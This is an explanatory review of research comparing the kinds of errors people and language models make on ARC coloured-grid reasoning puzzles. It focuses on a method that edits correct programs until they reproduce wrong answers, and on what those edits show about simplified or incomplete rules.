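François Chollet, a computer scientist, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a test of abstract reasoning. LeGris and colleagues used its coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically two to five. The person or model solving it has to work out the rule that links the grids in each pair, such as removing all but the largest shape, and build an answer by applying that rule to a new grid.

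As with open answers in arithmetic, a guess will almost never match a particular wrong answer. With ten colours, there are a billion ways to fill even a three-by-three grid. If several people independently give the same wrong grid, something about the puzzle probably led them to it. *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic* (2023) likewise argues that mistakes on ARC are informative because the solver generates the whole output. The puzzles also require no reading, so researchers can give them to children, adults and models. But people see coloured squares, while models usually receive rows of numbers that stand for colours.

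### Earlier studies of ARC errors

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles grouped under 16 concepts, such as *inside and outside*, so that researchers could test each concept in several puzzles. People generalised much better than the programs and language models of the time. In *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic*, people's errors usually kept the most important features of the correct rule and were closer to it than a neural network's errors.

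It is hard to tell from a wrong grid how close the solver was to the correct rule. *H-ARC* counted the cells that differed from the correct answer, but warned that an almost correct rule can produce a large difference. Someone who has the right rule but uses green instead of blue may get every coloured cell wrong.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, sorted errors by kind instead. They gave simplified puzzles to visitors at a science museum in Amsterdam, the youngest of them three years old, and to a few dozen language models. They distinguished three main kinds of error:

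- **Copy errors** repeat one of the grids in the puzzle, sometimes with small changes.
- **Concept errors** apply the right idea with a mistake, such as the wrong colour.
- **Matrix errors** combine the grids cell by cell, for example by laying all of them on top of one another.

Young children and models both often copied. Concept errors were more common in people, and matrix errors were more common in models. Some models seemed to do arithmetic with the numbers that stood for colours. Given purple (6) and teal (4), they answered orange (2). People saw no numbers, so they could not have made this error. Opiełka and colleagues doubt that the numbers explain all the matrix errors, because a model that could see the pictures also made many of them. But that model had received the numbers too.

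Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) later looked for faulty or unintended rules behind correct answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, they asked three reasoning models to state their rule in words as well as build the grid. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly, but its rule was to list the colour numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. That rule gives the middle number in a row such as 3, 5, 8, but in the row 5, 3, 8 it gives 5 instead of 3.

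When OpenAI's o3 received the puzzles as numbers and could run programs, about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is less certain, because people gave no rule, or one too unclear to classify, for about 19 per cent of their correct answers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work with numbers.

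When o3 received the puzzles as pictures instead, it produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent of them but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. So on some puzzles, o3 found the rule but failed to apply it.

### Editing a correct program until it goes wrong

LeGris and colleagues try to recover a solver's rule from a wrong grid without relying on an explanation. Their method follows the same idea as BUGGY, which altered parts of a correct subtraction procedure, but a language model suggests the alterations, so nobody has to compile a list of bugs by hand. It has four steps:

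1. Start with a program that solves the puzzle. The programs use a small language with 160 basic operations, such as rotating a grid or finding the most common colour. A person had already written programs for 400 of the 800 public puzzles, and a language model wrote most of the others.
2. Show a language model the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong grid. Ask it to change a few lines, at most eight, so that the program produces the wrong grid. It makes 15 suggestions for each grid.
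3. Make each suggested change, delete any lines that no longer affect the result, and run the program.
4. Keep the program only if its output matches the wrong grid. If the grid has ten or more cells, up to two of them may differ.

A bad suggestion from the language model does little harm, because the last step runs each program to check whether it works. For the 400 puzzles with hand-written programs, the researchers also tried every permitted change to a single line, more than 16 million in all. These changes reproduced 25.8 per cent of people's wrong attempts, about half as many as the language model's suggestions did.

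In one puzzle, each grid contains several shapes, and the rule is to colour the least common one red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer colours the rightmost shape red. The method reproduced this answer with a program that selects the rightmost shape, whereas the correct program selects the least common one.

| Grid | Is the least common shape also the rightmost? | Result of colouring the rightmost shape red |
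|---|---|---|
| First example | Yes | Correct |
| Second example | Yes | Correct |
| Third example | No | Wrong |
| New grid | No | The most frequent wrong answer |

Choosing by position is a shortcut here, since it picks out the red shape in the first two examples. It fails on the third, so a person who followed this rule must have either not checked that example or ignored the mismatch.

### Simpler rules and incomplete checks

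The human answers came from *H-ARC*. LeGris and colleagues removed blank answers, copies of a grid in the puzzle, and answers with only one or two wrong cells, which were probably slips of the mouse. This left 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people on the 723 puzzles for which they had a correct program. They could reproduce 49.1 per cent of these attempts, which is 38 per cent of the 9,449 wrong attempts they started with.

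Of the attempts they reproduced, 20.9 per cent came from programs that, like the rightmost rule, gave the right output for only some of the examples. These programs were more likely to fit only the first example or examples (35.8 per cent) than only the last (16.4 per cent). People may therefore form a rule from the first examples and stop checking once it seems good enough, which psychologists call *satisficing*. But puzzle designers may tend to put the simplest examples first. A rule that leaves out a later complication would then fit the early examples, whatever order people looked at them in.

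A larger group, 77.4 per cent, came from programs that fitted none of the examples. In another puzzle, the solver has to arrange four copies of a pattern in a square, each turned a further 90 degrees. Some people placed four copies without turning them. They are unlikely to have thought this was the rule, because the examples show the copies turned. They may have found turning them too laborious or lost track of the turns. A program can reproduce such an answer without expressing the rule the person had in mind. Removing answers with only one or two wrong cells does not remove slips this large.

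The researchers also found that people's errors corresponded to simpler rules. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, the programs that reproduced errors were on average 19.1 per cent shorter than the correct ones. Some of this reduction comes from the method, which replaces and deletes lines but cannot make a program longer. As a control, the researchers asked the language model to edit the same programs while still producing the correct grid. The resulting programs were only 5.2 per cent shorter, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. In one puzzle, the correct program must find which of eight rotations and reflections fits the surrounding cells. People often used a single fixed one instead, which made 14 lines of the program unnecessary.

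But the control may not remove the whole bias. A program that must still give the right answer can lose only lines it did not need, while one that gives a wrong answer can also lose lines it did. Almost any broken program could therefore come out shorter, even if nobody would follow it as a rule. Running the method on wrong grids that nobody gave as an answer could show how much of the difference reflects a human preference for simple rules.

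They then had a language model sort the programs for the same 400 puzzles by type of error. In 45.2 per cent of the reproduced attempts, the person had apparently performed the right operation but based it on the wrong attribute, for example by using position to decide which shape is red. Another 11.9 per cent left out part of the procedure, such as turning the copies, and 10.8 per cent used the wrong transformation, such as reflecting the copies instead of turning them. The model could not classify 22.3 per cent.

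To test these labels, LeGris and colleagues made 148 errors of known kinds. When the language model was given the program that had produced the error, it labelled the error correctly 85.1 per cent of the time. When the method had to find a program first, accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent at best, mainly because different programs can produce the same wrong grid. Suppose a rule expands single cells into squares of a new colour, and a solver leaves the old colour in the centre of each square. She may have recoloured only the background, which counts as applying the rule to too few cells, or drawn the outline and forgotten to fill it in, which counts as leaving out a step. Most of the test errors needed only one changed line, but the human errors needed almost three on average, so the labels may be less reliable for people's errors.

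### The errors of two reasoning models

For comparison, the researchers gave the 400 puzzles with hand-written programs ten times each to two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download and run. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes before answering. People got 59.9 per cent right on their first attempt.

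To compare errors on the same puzzles, they then used only the 56 on which people and all four model settings had each made at least one error that the method could reproduce. The last two columns of the table cover these puzzles. "Extra shortening" is how much shorter the error programs were than the controls.

| Model and setting | Puzzles right | Wrong attempts reproduced | Extra shortening (percentage points) | Wrong attribute |
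|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 52% | 11.9 | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 18.6 | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 23.3 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 29.3 | 43% |

Like people's errors, the models' errors corresponded to simplified rules, which often fitted only some of the examples and most often used the wrong attribute. Models simplified less in the settings where they were more accurate. The three GPT-OSS-120B settings are the best evidence for this, because they differ only in effort. The relationship across all the learners is less certain, because it rests on five points, one for people and four for the models.

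People and models can make similar kinds of error without thinking in similar ways. Any solver that stops searching for a rule too early is likely to settle on one that is simpler than the correct rule and fits only some of the examples. The method may also make the errors look more alike than they are, because it can reproduce only errors that are a few edits away from the correct program, and these will all resemble damaged versions of the correct rule. People and models might differ much more in the half of their errors that it leaves out. Some of those may follow rules more elaborate than the correct one, which the method is likely to miss.

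To test more directly whether the two groups' errors can be told apart, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on how each error program differed from the correct one, for example by having one rotation fewer. They then paired a human error with a model error on the same puzzle and scored each classifier on how often it gave the model error the higher probability of coming from a model. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 for people against all four settings together, and 0.68 to 0.77 for the medium- and low-effort settings taken singly. For the two most accurate settings, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

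Operations such as doubling or adding one appeared in 10 to 16 per cent of the models' errors but only about 5 per cent of people's. The models read the grids as numbers, which may have made such errors more likely, as it seems to have done in the museum study. People were more likely to skip a single step of drawing or colouring.

The weak results for the strongest settings do not show that their errors are like people's, because the classifiers had only 197 and 236 errors to learn from, compared with 991 for the low-effort setting. The comparison could also make errors look more different than they are, because one version of Gemini suggested the programs for people's errors and another suggested those for the models' errors. The first version was no longer available when the researchers analysed the models' errors. A classifier could therefore have learned to distinguish the versions of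 Gemini instead of the solvers. This probably had no large effect, because it should also have made the strongest settings easy to separate from people.

### Different puzzles

People and models mostly failed on different puzzles. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by how often people solved them, did the same for each model setting, and correlated the rankings. The correlation between people and each model setting was 0.30 to 0.34, whereas between model settings it was 0.49 to 0.82. Half of the comparisons between model settings are between two settings of GPT-OSS-120B, which may account for the highest correlations, but even the lowest is well above the correlations with people.

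The low-effort setting solved only a quarter of the puzzles and still agreed with people no better than the others did. This suggests that the correlation isn't low merely because the strong models solved too many puzzles to produce a useful ranking. Chance differences in who attempted each puzzle could lower the correlation. Correcting for this would require knowing how well the success rates of half the participants predict those of the other half.

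People and models can fail on different puzzles and still make similar kinds of error. People can see at once that a pattern is symmetrical, while a model that reads the pattern as rows of numbers may have to work it out. The model may find it easier than people do to count 37 scattered cells. They would then get stuck on different puzzles, but might both settle for a simpler rule. Error consistency records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so a researcher who used it alone would miss the similarity in the wrong answers. The kinds of error would reveal that similarity, but not the disagreement about which puzzles are hard.

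It also limits what we can learn from the 56 shared puzzles. These were difficult for people and for all the models, including the most accurate, so they are unlikely to be typical. The comparison of errors leaves out many puzzles that are hard for people and easy for models, or the reverse.

### When the best systems make hardly any errors

The two models were far from the best available. LeGris and colleagues note that the most capable models now score close to the maximum on ARC. A model that got 98 per cent of 400 puzzles right would make only eight errors. If the method could reproduce half of them, a researcher would have four wrong answers to use in describing how the model reasons.

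Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may also follow a rule that fits every example but isn't the one the designer had in mind. On the shared puzzles, such rules accounted for 6.7 per cent of the errors reproduced for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. As models improve, such answers could make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

Researchers can find more errors by asking a model to use the same rule in other ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) apply the potemkin study's approach to ARC. They ask a model to write the rule as a program, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input. Some of the faulty pairs contain wrong grids that people gave in *H-ARC*. Three leading models from early 2026 solved 84 to 89 per cent of the 400 ordinary puzzles,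 mostly at low reasoning effort. These three models and two weaker ones each passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of puzzles.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each test 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. As with the potemkin rates, we also need a human baseline to judge the failures. The programs that models write are still useful evidence, because even a wrong program gives researchers a definite rule they can run on any grid. But models' answers often didn't match their own program's output, even when the program was correct, so the program may not be the rule a model uses to build its answer.

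Another way to get more errors is to make new puzzles. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 puzzles based on the 16 concepts in the 2023 ConceptARC benchmark. Each has three examples and ten new grids to solve, instead of ConceptARC's three. Qwen3.5-27B did best of the open-weight models they tested, solving 63.5 per cent of the grids. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83 per cent) and badly on those that involve counting (33 per cent) or judging whether things are the same or different (36 per cent).

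Qwen3.5-27B solved some but not all of the ten grids in 70 per cent of the puzzles, all ten in 23 per cent and none in 7 per cent. If it had understood each rule either fully or not at all, and made no slips, it would have solved all the grids of a puzzle or almost none. If its errors had been slips spread evenly over all the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1 per cent of the puzzles. An incomplete rule would also give mixed results. For example, if the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red, a model that always colours the rightmost shape red will be right whenever the least common shape is on the right.

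Repeating the same ten grids would help to separate these explanations, since a model with an incomplete rule should fail on the same grids each time, while random slips should fall on different ones. The extra grids could also test the programs that LeGris and colleagues recover more strictly. So far, each program has had to reproduce only one wrong grid, which the language model already had when it suggested the edits. With ten grids, a researcher could recover a program from one wrong answer and check whether it predicts the other nine answers, both right and wrong, much as Brown and colleagues did with a pupil's sums.
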